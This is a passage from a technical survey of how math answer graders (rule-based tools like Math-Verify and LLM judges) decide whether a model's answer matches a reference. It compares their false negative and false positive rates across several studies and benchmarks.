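    if there is an error or time runs out: continue
    return WRONG
```

The reference cascade that Xin tested has the same three stages and the same tolerance. *Entropy Regularization* uses a tighter tolerance of one in a million. It also normalizes both answers under two sets of conventions and accepts a match under either, so answers can still match when one set handles an expression badly.

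The table compares the MATH normalizer with the cascade above on five pairs.

| Reference and response | Should they match? | MATH normalizer | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 and 0.5 | yes, unless the form matters | accepts | accepts |
| (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1 | yes, unless the form matters | rejects | accepts |
| 5 and x = 5 | yes, if the problem asks for x | accepts | rejects |
| the point (1, 2) and the interval (1, 2) | no | accepts | accepts |
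| 3 hours and 180 minutes | yes, unless the problem sets the unit | rejects | rejects |

The normalizer accepts the first pair through its special rule for 0.5, and the cascade accepts it by calculating that 1/2 − 0.5 = 0. Matching the second pair requires algebra.

The simpler program does better on the third pair because Rule 9 removes "x =". The cascade tries to subtract an equation from a number, which produces an error and a verdict of WRONG. Graders used in practice usually run a full normalizer first, so they accept this pair. The cascade here only removes spaces, to keep the effects of algebra separate from those of normalization.

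Both programs accept the point and the interval as a match because the strings are identical. This is usually harmless, since the problem normally makes clear which is meant. It causes an error only if the response is based on a misreading of the problem but happens to contain the same characters.

For the last pair, SymPy may fail to parse the words or may treat them as unrelated variables. Either way, the difference doesn't simplify to 0. Deleting the units doesn't help, because that leaves 3 and 180. A grader would need a table of unit conversions.

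### How Math-Verify works

Hugging Face's Math-Verify, which replaced the old grader on the leaderboard, follows the same general plan but handles many more kinds of answer. Its official repository describes three steps: extraction, parsing and comparison. The newest version listed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is 0.9.0, released on January 10, 2026, and Xin was still using it in September.

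The user chooses which kinds of answer the program extracts: LaTeX, plain expressions such as 1/2, or literal strings such as the letter of a multiple-choice answer. By default, it looks for both LaTeX and plain expressions. Its search patterns are ordered from the most specific answer format to the most general. If a pattern matches in several places, the program tries the last place first. It keeps the first match that it can convert into a SymPy object.

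Simpler graders use only the last boxed expression and mark the response wrong if they can't parse it. Math-Verify can try another candidate. This recovers some correct answers, but the next candidate may be a different expression from elsewhere in the response.

The LaTeX patterns match only text inside a mathematical environment, such as a box or a pair of dollar signs. Without one, they don't match even a string as short as "x = 1".

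**Parsing.** The program first deletes units, repairs malformed commands such as `frac13`, converts 10% to 0.1 and reduces "x = 1" to 1. Then it parses the result with a grammar, a set of rules for how expressions fit together. One rule might define a fraction as `\frac` followed by two groups, each of which can be any expression, including another fraction. The grammar can therefore handle nesting to any depth, which is difficult with string replacements. A tool called ANTLR4 supplies the code that applies the grammar, and the output is a SymPy object.

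**Comparison.** The program tries several tests, and for ordinary expressions they run roughly as follows:

1. Are the normalized strings identical?
2. Do the expressions have the same structure, as a + b and b + a do in SymPy?
3. Are the numerical values equal to within a set precision, as 0.333333 and 1/3 are?
4. Does the difference simplify to 0?

Other kinds of answer have their own tests. The program compares finite sets element by element and intervals by their endpoints. It can evaluate unions, so {1, 3} ∪ {2, 4} matches {1, 2, 3, 4}. Matrices must have the same shape and matching entries. Inequalities can be reversed, so a < 2 matches 2 > a.

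In the table, these rules would correct the cascade's verdict on 5 and x = 5. They would not match 3 hours with 180 minutes, because the program deletes the units without converting them.

The repository also compares graders on MATH. The score is 8.0% with the grader from a popular evaluation harness, 12.9% with Qwen's grader and 13.3% with Math-Verify. Qwen's grader therefore produces most of Math-Verify's gain over the harness. A higher score doesn't prove that a grader is better, since accepting wrong answers would also raise it.

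### When parsing changes the reference

A grader parses both the reference answer and the response, and parsing can change either one. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, compared five rule-based graders before training their reasoning models. They checked a small sample by hand and found that Qwen's parser could lose information, such as the exponent in a boxed a². They excluded that grader and another, PRIME, which sometimes stalled. Of the remaining three, a version of the original MATH grader and a grader from the DeepScaleR project accepted more wrong answers and rejected more correct ones than Math-Verify did.

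Suppose the reference answer is a², and a parser drops the exponent from both the reference and the response. A correct answer of a² still matches, but so does a wrong answer of a. If the parser drops the exponent only from the reference, the grader rejects a² and accepts a. The error affects every response to that problem, because the grader compares them all with the same altered reference.

He and colleagues found that Math-Verify could also alter a reference when they passed it in directly. They fixed this by wrapping the reference in `\boxed{}` first. They don't explain why this works, but the repository's rule about environments suggests a reason. Without a box, the program may not recognize the reference as LaTeX, and the patterns for plain expressions may then match only part of it. With the box, the program looks for the reference the same way it looks for an answer in a response.

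Their final grader first extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning, parses it, and compares the resulting string with the stored, unparsed reference. It runs Math-Verify's full comparison with the boxed reference only if the two differ, so an exact match succeeds even if parsing would have damaged the reference.

### How failures become wrong answers

Most graders can return only true or false, even when they meet an unsupported symbol or time out. A crash on one response would stop a run of many thousands, so programmers catch the error and return false. The PRM800K grader does this for every error in its algebra step, and the Qwen grader returns false when time runs out.

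Researchers often adopt the same convention explicitly. *Can Computation from Earlier Problems Help LLMs Solve New Ones?* (2026) counts extraction failures as incorrect. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* also counts MATH answers that fail symbolic parsing as incorrect in most of its experiments. This is defensible if following a format is part of the test. It is harder to defend in a test of a reward model, because a timeout counts against a confidence of 95% exactly as a wrong answer would.

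The failures are also easy to overlook. According to Hugging Face's *Releases*, Math-Verify has recorded internal errors only in its debugging log since version 0.8.0, unless the user sets the `raise_on_error` option. With the default settings, a user sees a list of verdicts and no sign that some came from errors.

Xin shows how much this can matter by recording crashes and timeouts separately from rejections. The test used reference answers rewritten in ways that preserve their meaning, so every one should have been accepted. The three-stage cascade returned a verdict on 87.3% of them, and all those verdicts were right. Counting the other 12.7% as rejections would make the cascade seem bad at algebra, when it actually can't read some of its inputs. The same practice makes a grader look better on wrong answers, since one that crashed on all of them would appear to have a false positive rate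 of 0.

Occasionally a grader marks a response correct after a failure instead. The MATH code prints a warning and returns true if both the reference and the response are missing. In nvan13's copy, the modified error handler compares the first answer with itself, so whenever that comparison succeeds, the grader accepts the response regardless of the other answer.

### Argument order and versions

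Equality is symmetric in mathematics, but Math-Verify's comparison function is not. It expects the reference first and the response second, and Hugging Face documents two cases in which swapping them changes the verdict:

| Reference | Response | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 < x < 2 | (1, 2) | accepts |
| (1, 2) | 1 < x < 2 | rejects |
| 101 | a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 | accepts |
| a + 2z = 2z + a = 101 | 101 | rejects |

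Math-Verify rejects inequalities when the reference answer is an interval, so that a model in training can't earn rewards by copying the question. For example, the solution of 3 < 2x + 1 < 5 is the interval (1, 2), but the original inequality describes the same set of numbers. The rule also rejects the correct response 1 < x < 2. Users can turn the rule off. Math-Verify also assumes that the reference is already in the preferred form, so it looks for a final value in a chain of equations only when the reference is a single value.

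A programmer who passes the arguments in the wrong order gets no error message. The mistake affects only certain kinds of answer, and most verdicts stay the same because most answers are numbers.

Changing the version can have a similar effect. PyPI lists 17 releases, 15 of them from January 21 to February 27, 2025. According to the release notes, version 0.7.0 changed how the program handles assignments such as x = 5, and 0.8.0 changed how it handles multiple boxes and boxes containing units or percentages. A response with its answer in two boxes could therefore be marked wrong under one version and correct under the next. He and colleagues, however, used both 0.5.2 and 0.6.0 and noticed only trivial differences.

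Math-Verify supports three versions of ANTLR4, the software that runs the grammar, and Xin used one version for the whole audit because behavior differs between them. Verdicts also depend on the settings. When set to look only for plain expressions, Math-Verify rejected `\dfrac{1}{2}` when the reference was `\frac{1}{2}`, although the two differ only in printed size. It did not reject that pair when set to look for LaTeX, but it rejected `\frac{1}{2}` followed by a period under both settings. Xin recommends that papers report the grader's name, version, extraction settings and runtime, which they almost never do.

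## How often do rule-based graders err, and on which answers?

Published estimates of the share of correct answers that rule-based graders reject range from about 5% to 65%. The studies used different graders and answers, and some measured a different quantity under the same name. Accepting a wrong answer is a rarer error in most tests, but it happens mostly on certain kinds of answer.

### Rewriting correct answers

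To count a grader's false negatives, researchers need to know which of the rejected answers were correct, and they usually ask people or a language model. Xin instead changes a reference answer such as `\frac{1}{2}` in a way that can't affect its meaning, for example by adding a line break. The changed answer must still be correct, so a grader that rejects it has produced a false negative. Similarly, adding 1 to a whole-number answer makes it wrong, so a grader that accepts it has produced a false positive. Researchers normally use this method, called metamorphic testing, on models rather than on graders.

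Xin collected 2,990 reference answers from GSM8K, MATH and Big-Math. Sets and intervals are very rare in these datasets, so Xin generated another 2,000 answers to have enough of them. Xin then applied 43 kinds of change to the answers and ran four graders on the results, producing 307,420 verdicts. The table covers only the changes that preserve meaning.

| Grader | Rewrites | Accepted | Rejected | No verdict |
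|---|---|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek's math model | 28,570 | 95.2% | 4.8% | 0% |
| Three-stage cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 0% | 12.7% |
| Math-Verify, looking for LaTeX | 31,266 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 0% |
| Math-Verify, looking for plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |

If the cascade counted its crashes and timeouts as rejections, as most graders do, its false negative rate on these rewrites would be 12.7%.

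The string normalizer ranks first partly because Xin tested each grader only on the kinds of answer it is supposed to handle. Its score therefore leaves out sets and unreduced fractions, all of which it rejects. Including them would lower its acceptance rate from 95.2% to 87.0%, almost the same as the cascade's. Xin's counts also imply that these two graders fail on nearly the same inputs, but the string normalizer rejects them while the cascade gives no verdict. Without the 2,000 generated answers, acceptance rates range from 57.5% to 88.3%, and the cascade ranks slightly ahead of the string normalizer.

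### Periods, line breaks and settings

Xin's audit found that changes to spacing and punctuation, even a stray period or line break, caused 93.0% of Math-Verify's failures when it was looking for LaTeX and 74.1% when it was looking for plain expressions. Before the audit, the best-known figure for such failures was that one evaluation program matched only about 94% of reference answers with themselves. The usual explanation had been the difficulty of parsing LaTeX.

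The 93.0% depends on the mix of tests, however, because half of the rewrites changed spacing or punctuation. The rejection rate for each kind of change gives a fairer comparison. These are the rates for Math-Verify looking for LaTeX:

| What the rewrite changed | Rewrites | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% |
| Spacing and punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% |
| Bracket commands, such as `\left(` for `(` | 1,067 | 18.7% |
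| Square roots | 404 | 0.2% |
| Fraction commands, such as `\dfrac` for `\frac` | 4,146 | 0.0% |
| Fractions left unreduced | 2,062 | 0.0% |

Math-Verify failed on sets at the same rate as on spacing and punctuation, but sets make up only 3.8% of its failures because the test contained so few of them. They would matter much more on a benchmark where many problems have several solutions. Punctuation probably matters less in real use than in this test, because a model that boxes its answer usually puts the period outside the box, where extraction drops it. Xin doesn't estimate the effect on any model's score, because real responses don't contain these variations in equal numbers.

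The two Math-Verify configurations, which differ in only one setting, gave different verdicts on 49.9% of the rewrites. This difference can explain some seemingly contradictory results. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) includes a manual audit of MATH-500 in which Math-Verify failed to match `\dfrac{1}{4}` with `\frac{1}{4}`. In Xin's test, such pairs failed only under the plain-expression setting, which rejected 93.8% of them, so the failure in the audit probably came from the setting or from an answer outside any mathematical environment. The audit also found that Math-Verify and a second grader both rejected "C" when the reference answer was `\text{(C)}`, which changing a setting would not obviously fix.

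Some differences between configurations are by design. Math-Verify accepted every answer in scientific notation when set to look for LaTeX and none when set to look for plain expressions. Xin reports these cases separately and doesn't count them as errors, because the plain-expression setting was never promised to support scientific notation. Correct answers in that notation still get no credit under that setting.

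### Near misses on large numbers

Xin also tested the graders on whole numbers that were wrong by exactly 1. Three of the four configurations rejected all of them. The cascade accepted 16.0%, because of the tolerance in its numerical comparison. It accepts a response a when the reference is r if

|a − r| ≤ 0.0001 × |r|.

The right side is the allowed error, and it reaches 1 when r is 10,000. The cascade therefore rejects 10,000 when the reference is 9,999, because the allowed error is only 0.9999, but it accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. For larger references, it accepts every answer that is off by 1, and the allowed error keeps growing. When the reference is 1,000,000, the cascade accepts anything from 999,900 to 1,000,100.

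Xin's results match this calculation exactly. The cascade accepted none of the 1,081 near misses with a reference below 10,000, and all 206 with a reference of 10,000 or more. The 16.0% is 206 divided by 1,287, so it depends on how many large references Xin happened to include. On AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, the cascade would never make this error. On a set of counting problems with five-digit answers, it would accept every response that was off by one, a common mistake in counting.

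The tolerance is meant for rounded decimals, such as 0.66667 for 2/3. Whole numbers don't need it, so a grader could avoid the problem by comparing them exactly. Tightening the tolerance to one part in a million would only raise the threshold to 1,000,000. The Qwen grader uses the same relative tolerance as the cascade, so it should make the same error.

### Other wrong acceptances

Extraction can also let wrong answers through. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) ran 120 wrong math answers through a series of increasingly strict graders. A grader that took the first number in the response accepted 100 of them, a false positive rate of 83%. Requiring an explicit marker before the final answer reduced this to 28 (23%), and a tighter comparison of numbers reduced it to 0.

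Complicated answers lead even Math-Verify to accept some wrong responses and reject some correct ones. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) compared Math-Verify with OpenAI's o3 as a judge on problems whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. They sampled 200 responses on which the two disagreed, half accepted only by Math-Verify and half only by o3. Two people then judged each response, and they agreed with each other on 168.

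The judge was right on 158 of the 168 responses, and Math-Verify on the other 10. People considered 93 of the responses wrong. Math-Verify correctly rejected at most 10 of those, so it accepted at least 83 wrong answers. This doesn't give a false positive rate, because the sample left out every response on which the two graders agreed. Still, wrong acceptances may be more common on answers like these than on simpler problems, where they were nearly absent.

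The wrong rejections that Aggarwal and colleagues describe are often easy for a human reader to spot. One rejected response wrote −4in where the reference had −4ni with an upright i. Another gave the right infinite product but called its index m instead of n, and the reference also began with the words "The generating function is".

### Error rates on real responses

Xin's rewrites show which variations a grader can handle, but not how often models produce them. Huang and colleagues tested graders on real model responses, treating GPT-4o's labels as correct. The responses, two per problem, came from four language models and covered 1,000 problems from each of four datasets. GPT-4o's agreement with two human annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

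Huang and colleagues compared the graders on responses from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the strongest of the four models. The table shows each grader's false negative rate b, which is one minus the reported recall. The grader from VERL, a widely used training library, mostly compares strings, while the other two use symbolic algebra.

| Grader | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | Average |
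|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 14% |
| Qwen | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 8% |
| Math-Verify | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 7% |

Huang and colleagues give an average of 14% for rule-based graders in general, but that figure comes from the VERL row alone. Math-Verify and Qwen, which can handle algebra, reject about half as many correct answers. Among the math datasets, all three graders do worst on Skywork-OR1, which is harder. On WebInstruct-Verified, which covers subjects such as physics and finance, b rises to 65% for VERL, 53% for Math-Verify and 42% for Qwen.

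In one failure they print, the reference answer is the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the response writes it out as n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

The false negative rate also rises with the strength of the model. Huang and colleagues ran Math-Verify on the responses of all four models and found an average recall of 0.92 for the two that reason at length, well below its recall for the two weaker ones. They attribute this to strong models solving complicated problems that weak models get wrong, whose answers are harder to match. A reward model may therefore look more overconfident when tested on responses from a strong model than on responses from a weak one, even if its scores are equally accurate for both.

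The smallest of these rates are the least certain. GPT-4o's labels have an F1 score of 0.98 against human judgments, so roughly one label in fifty may be wrong. Errors at that rate could noticeably change an estimate of 5% but hardly affect one of 22%.

On the four math datasets, precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, was above 99% in every case except Math-Verify on Skywork-OR1, where it was 98.8%. The false positive rate a can still be well above 1% when most responses are correct, because a few accepted wrong answers barely affect precision but can be a sizable share of all the wrong answers. For example, suppose 900 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a grader accepts 792 of these along with 8 of the 100 wrong ones. Its precision is 792/800 = 99%, but it has accepted 8% of the wrong answers.

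### What the 38.5% figure measures

The 38.5% false omission rate that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025). Xu's team had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answer each problem in a version of Big-Math four times, and graded the boxed answers with PRIME, a rule-based grader. Two language models then reviewed the 226,000 responses that PRIME rejected and agreed that 87,000 were correct.

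Xu and colleagues checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake. They didn't check a sample of the remaining rejections, where at least one of the language models judged the response wrong, so the true share of correct answers could be higher than 38.5%.

The false negative rate would be the same 87,000 divided by all correct responses, including those PRIME accepted. These denominators are easy to confuse. Even the abstract of *TinyV* describes the 38% as a share of model-generated responses, and Xin cites false negative rates "near 38%", probably based on the same figure.

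A small example shows how to convert one rate into the other. Suppose a grader accepts 600 responses, all correct, and rejects 400, of which 154 are correct. The false omission rate is 154/400 = 38.5%. There are 600 + 154 = 754 correct responses altogether, so the false negative rate is 154/754 = 20.4%. If we keep the rejected responses the same and change only the number of accepted ones, the result is very different:

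| Correct and accepted | Correct but rejected | All rejected | False omission rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 154 | 400 | 38.5% | 60.6% |
| 600 | 154 | 400 | 38.5% | 20.4% |
| 1,400 | 154 | 400 | 38.5% | 9.9% |

*TinyV* was probably closest to the last row. It had four responses to each of 250,000 problems, or a million in total. If PRIME rejected 226,000 and correctly accepted the other 774,000, then b was 87/(774 + 87), or about 10%. It was somewhat higher if many responses had no box, since Xu and colleagues left those out. A rate of about 10% is close to the rates Huang and colleagues found, and far from 38.5%.

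The two rates can move in opposite directions. Huang and colleagues included a baseline that accepts responses at random from those Math-Verify rejected, so its precision roughly estimates the share of rejected responses that were correct. That share was higher on MATH (24%) than on Skywork-OR1 (18%), although Math-Verify's false negative rate was lower on MATH (5%, compared with 12%). The model got most MATH problems right, so there were few wrong answers to reject, and the grader's mistakes made up a larger share of the rejections.

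### Which answers PRIME rejected

Xu and colleagues had a language model sort the errors into seven groups. The largest group involved ordinary language in the response or the reference, followed by formatting and then notation. These are examples from their list:

| Kind of difference | Reference | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Any odd number of participants | odd |
| Language | 16, 3, 1, 1 | w = 16, d = 3, a = 1, b = 1 |
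| Formatting | 18.8° | 18.8 |
| Notation | (−∞, −5) | k < −5 |
| Notation | 1 ± √19 | 1 + √19, 1 − √19 |
| Algebraic form | 2^(−2/3) | 1/∛4 |
| Numerical form | 600/7 | 85.71 |
| Order of a list | (6,3), (9,3), (9,5), (54,5) | (9,3), (6,3), (54,5), (9,5) |
| Choice of symbol | a solution containing πk | the same solution with nπ |

Only the algebraic example needs symbolic work. Most of the others need either a rule that someone could write or information from the problem. For example, a grader can't recognize "odd" as a complete answer unless it uses the fact that the problem asked about the number of participants.

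As with 0.67 for 2/3, some of these cases would not count as grader errors under a stricter standard. For example, 85.71 only approximates 600/7, and Xu and colleagues also list a response of 1.3% where the reference answer is 1.27%. CN_K12, a collection of Chinese school problems, had the highest error rate of any source, and more than half of its rejected responses were correct.

### How much scores change

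When Hugging Face regraded its leaderboard, the average model got credit for 61 more problems, which raised its math score by 4.66 percentage points. The gains were largest in algebra (8.27 points) and prealgebra (6.93), which Hugging Face attributes to the number of answers that are sets or matrices. A few models gained nearly 90 points in these subjects. Scores for Qwen's models more than doubled, and many models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

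A gain of 4.66 points can mean a much larger false negative rate. If a model truly solves 25% of the problems, 4.66 points is almost a fifth of its correct answers. Hugging Face lists failures in extraction, parsing and comparison but doesn't report how much each contributed.

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) comes closer to separating them. It graded the same outputs from Alibaba's Qwen3 models in three ways. The prompt asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the models had been trained to put their answers in a box and often did only that. Grader A looked for the "Answer:" line and compared strings after normalization. Grader B did the same but looked for a box if there was no such line. Grader C was Math-Verify. Each score below is the percentage of responses marked correct, with eight per problem.

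| Model and benchmark | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55 | 78.15 | 96.35 |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 35.05 | 71.73 | 94.53 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | 5.00 | 73.33 | 75.83 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 2.92 | 65.42 | 66.67 |

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, looking for a boxed answer added 59.60 points. This gain comes entirely from extraction, since A and B compare answers in the same way. Sang, Xu and colleagues had run into the same problem earlier in *Answer Format Sensitivity in Qwen3 Math Reasoning Evaluation*, where relying on the "Answer:" line left their MATH-500 scores 20 to more than 40 points below those in Qwen3's technical report.

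Switching from B to C added another 18.20 points. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* credits this gain to symbolic equivalence, with examples such as 2√2 for √8 and x² − 2x + 1 for (x − 1)². But Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, which could account for some of the gain.

AIME answers are whole numbers, so symbolic algebra should make almost no difference there, and any gain from switching from B to C should come mostly from extraction. The switch added only 2.50 and 1.25 points, which is 2% to 3% of the responses that C accepted. If extraction matters about as much on MATH-500, it accounts for 2 or 3 of the 18.20 points, and equivalence for roughly 15. This split is rough, because MATH-500 has answers in words and letters that may be harder to extract than integers.

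Which model scores higher depends on the grader. On MATH-500, the 14-billion-parameter model leads by 16.50 points under grader A, but the smaller model leads by 6.42 points under B and 1.82 under C.

Training can also change how often a grader errs, because it changes how a model writes. The same study graded Qwen3-8B before and after CRISP, a training method that teaches a model to give shorter responses. Grader A's score rose from 18.55 to 84.97, while grader C's fell from 96.35 to 93.00. The trained model often wrote only the "Answer:" line, without a box, and C could parse such a line only if it contained a number or simple arithmetic. Adding a second extraction pass for these lines raised C's score for the trained model by 3.23 points, to about 96.2, but raised its score for the original model by at most 0.73 points. Most of the apparent improvement under A and most of the apparent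 decline under C therefore came from the graders.

### Why the published rates differ

Even on MATH problems, estimates of b range widely. Huang and colleagues found 5% for Math-Verify and 8% for VERL. Gupta and Joshi cite 10.4% for another rule-based grader on MATH-500. If we treat grader C's verdicts on Qwen3-8B as correct, b is about 19% for grader B and 81% for grader A.

A format mismatch explains the 81%. Grader A would have done much better with a model that followed the prompt, as it did after CRISP training. A grader's error rate therefore depends on the prompt and the model. It depends just as much on the kinds of answer being graded. With the same model, Math-Verify's error rate is ten times as high on general science as on MATH.

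Xin's acceptance rates of 53.8% to 95.2% come from artificial rewrites. Xin chose the variations, and half of them are in spacing and punctuation. Real responses contain fewer stray line breaks and more of the changes in wording and notation that Xu and colleagues found. To calculate b for a particular test from Xin's rates, one would need to know how often the model produces each variation.

The measured error rate also depends on where the correct verdicts come from. Xin's method needs no judge, but it covers only equivalences that a program can generate. It would not produce "odd" from "Any odd number of participants". Language models can recognize such a match, but they can also be too lenient, for example with rounded decimals. The leaderboard and Qwen3 comparisons use Math-Verify as the better grader, so they miss any correct answers that Math-Verify rejects and any wrong ones it accepts.

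For a test of a reward model on competition problems with boxed answers, the closest estimate of grader error is the 5% to 12% that Huang and colleagues report for Math-Verify. A string-matching grader would err more often, at 8% to 22%. Neither range applies if the answers are matrices or sentences, or if the model and the grader use different answer formats.

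## How do language-model judges compare answers, and how do they err?

An LLM judge can recognize matches that no rule covers. In one problem from Huang and colleagues, the reference answer is π/4 and the response is 45°. A rule-based grader rejected the response, but a small DeepSeek model converted the degrees to radians and accepted it. *Rethinking Math Reasoning Evaluation* (Yosef, Anschel and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing symbolic comparison with an LLM judge and presents cases that the symbolic graders in two popular frameworks, Lighteval and SimpleRL, get wrong. These examples show where rules fail, but they don't measure how often a judge makes mistakes.

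### What a judge reads and returns

Huang and colleagues' shortest judge prompt includes only the reference and the extracted answer. The judge has to output a boxed 1 if the two are mathematically equivalent and a boxed 0 if not. A longer version adds the problem and instructions to compare the answers step by step before giving a verdict.

Judges sometimes can't recognize a match without seeing the problem, such as when the answer is "Yes" and the reference is 28/52. To reduce overthinking, Huang and colleagues still left the problem out for judges with no special training.

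A judge that reads the whole response doesn't need a program to extract the answer, but the response can be long. *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on about 4,000 responses to university-level and competition questions in four sciences, and the responses averaged 4,553 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They often contain intermediate results and revised conclusions. In some, the derivation reaches the right result but the stated final answer is different, and the human annotators counted these as wrong.

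Many judges write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Li and colleagues limited the judges' output to 8 tokens in some tests and about 4,000 in others. Under the short limit, the Qwen3 and DeepSeek models produced no valid verdicts because they were still reasoning when they reached it. Under the long limit, Qwen3-14B judged 85.4% of the math responses correctly, more than any other judge that read whole responses.

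Judges rely heavily on the reference answer. Another benchmark named *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested them with and without it. Without the reference, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and all but the smallest model lost between 5 and 19 points. A judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is right, as a reward model does. When Yan and colleagues gave reward models one correct and one wrong response to each question, the models scored the correct one higher 62% to 78% of the time.

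### Judges trained for the task

Developers can also train a model specifically to compare answers. *xVerify* (2025) introduced a family of such models, which output only a verdict. Their training data consists of long responses that GPT-4o and human annotators labeled in several rounds. In the paper's own tests, even the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, did better than every other method except GPT-4o. It did worse in tests by Yan and colleagues, where it scored 82.5% accuracy, compared with 92.0% for Qwen3-4B, a general model without this training.

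*CompassVerifier* (2025) describes another family of judges, intended both for evaluating models and for supplying rewards in training. TinyV, the small model that Xu and colleagues trained, checks only answers that a rule-based grader has rejected, to find any that are correct. Gupta and Joshi point out that TinyV's own false positive rate is unreported.

Huang and colleagues also trained a judge, starting from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters. They had the model judge responses several times, kept the judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's, and trained it on about 20,000 of these. On answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its average recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. Training may not explain all of the improvement, because the trained judge, unlike the original, was also given the math problem.

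### Error rates on answers that rules rejected

Huang and colleagues tested most judges on the answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, using GPT-4o's labels as the truth, and reported precision and recall. The false negative rate on these answers, b₂, is one minus the recall. The false positive rate, a₂, takes a few more steps to calculate.

For general-verifier, a trained judge with 1.5 billion parameters, a₂ is roughly 3% on the Skywork-OR1 dataset. About 18% of the rejected answers there were correct, so 1,000 rejections would include 180 correct answers and 820 wrong ones. The judge's recall is 84%, so it would accept 151 of the 180 correct answers. Its precision is 86%, so those 151 would be 86% of its acceptances, and it would also accept about 25 of the 820 wrong answers, or 3%.

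The same calculation gives these approximate rates for other judges:

| Judge | MATH: b₂ | MATH: a₂ | Skywork-OR1: b₂ | Skywork-OR1: a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 4% | 55% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57% | 1% | 66% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47% | 3% | 56% | 3% |
| xVerify-3B | 8% | 2% | 29% | 2% |
| general-verifier | 7% | 2% | 16% | 3% |

The general models missed about half of the correct answers, while the two trained judges accepted most of them. All five accepted only a small share of the wrong answers. Qwen2.5-7B's precision on Skywork-OR1 was still only 64%, mostly because there were so many wrong answers it could accept by mistake.

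### Tests with human labels

Yan and colleagues had at least two people label every response in their benchmark. Half of the 2,000 responses in the standard set are correct, and slightly more than half are answers to math problems. For the hard set, they ran five language models as judges on about 1.45 million responses and kept those on which the models split three to two. They chose 2,000 of these for people to label, then removed the unsuitable ones, which left 1,000 responses, 291 of them correct.

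| Grader | Accuracy, standard set | Accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.3% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| xVerify-8B | 92.0% | 83.1% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| Rejecting every response | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The last row is a calculation, not a result from the paper. GPT-4o did barely better on the hard set than a program that rejects every answer. The hard set also favors strict graders, which helps explain why Math-Verify overtook GPT-4o there. It is unfair to the five models used to select it, including Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B, because at least two of them had to be wrong in each case, so their average accuracy could hardly exceed 60%.

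Even good judges were less accurate on some kinds of answer. GPT-4o was right on 97% of integers in the standard set, but on only 87% of answers with several values and 78% of equations. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected a list because its values came in a different order, or an expression because it wasn't simplified. Rule-based graders make some of the same mistakes.

Li and colleagues report accuracy and recall but not false positive rates. Their percentages for mathematics fit a set of 999 responses, 362 of them correct, so we can calculate both error rates. When the judges read whole responses and could write at length, xVerify-3B had b = 43% and a = 5%, Qwen3-14B b = 20% and a = 12%, and general-verifier b = 12% and a = 42%.

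General-verifier accepted only about 3% of the wrong answers in the Skywork-OR1 test, where it compared extracted answers. It is uncertain why the rate rose to 42% in the other study, because the two studies used different problems, prompts and inputs. Some of the 42% may also be outputs with no readable verdict. But the rate measured in one study can't be used as an estimate for another.

### Older results

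Chernyshev, Polshkov and colleagues (2024), in *U-MATH*, tested judges on 1,084 solutions to university-level problems, chosen because they were difficult to grade. People and a program for checking algebraic equivalence supplied the labels. The judges saw the problem, the reference answer and the whole solution. These are some of their error rates:

| Judge | False positive rate a | False negative rate b | J = 1 − a − b |
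|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 15.5% | 22.5% | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 14.1% | 29.9% | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.5% | 37.5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 22.9% | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 33.2% | 19.1% | 0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% | 51.3% | 0.05 |

As a judge, Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance. GPT-4o was a better judge than Qwen2.5-Math-72B, even though it solved 46% of the benchmark's text problems and Qwen2.5-Math-72B solved 59%.

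These figures are out of date, since all of these models are from 2024. The newest judges in the two VerifyBench studies are from 2025, so those rates probably overstate the errors of the best judges of late 2026. Newer judges still had difficulty marking a student's working against a rubric, which is a different task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that leading judges failed on 28.7% of solutions by high-school students and 12.8% of solutions by language models to the same problems. These rates are for marking whole solutions, so they don't estimate a or b for matching final answers.

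### Are judges too lenient or too strict?

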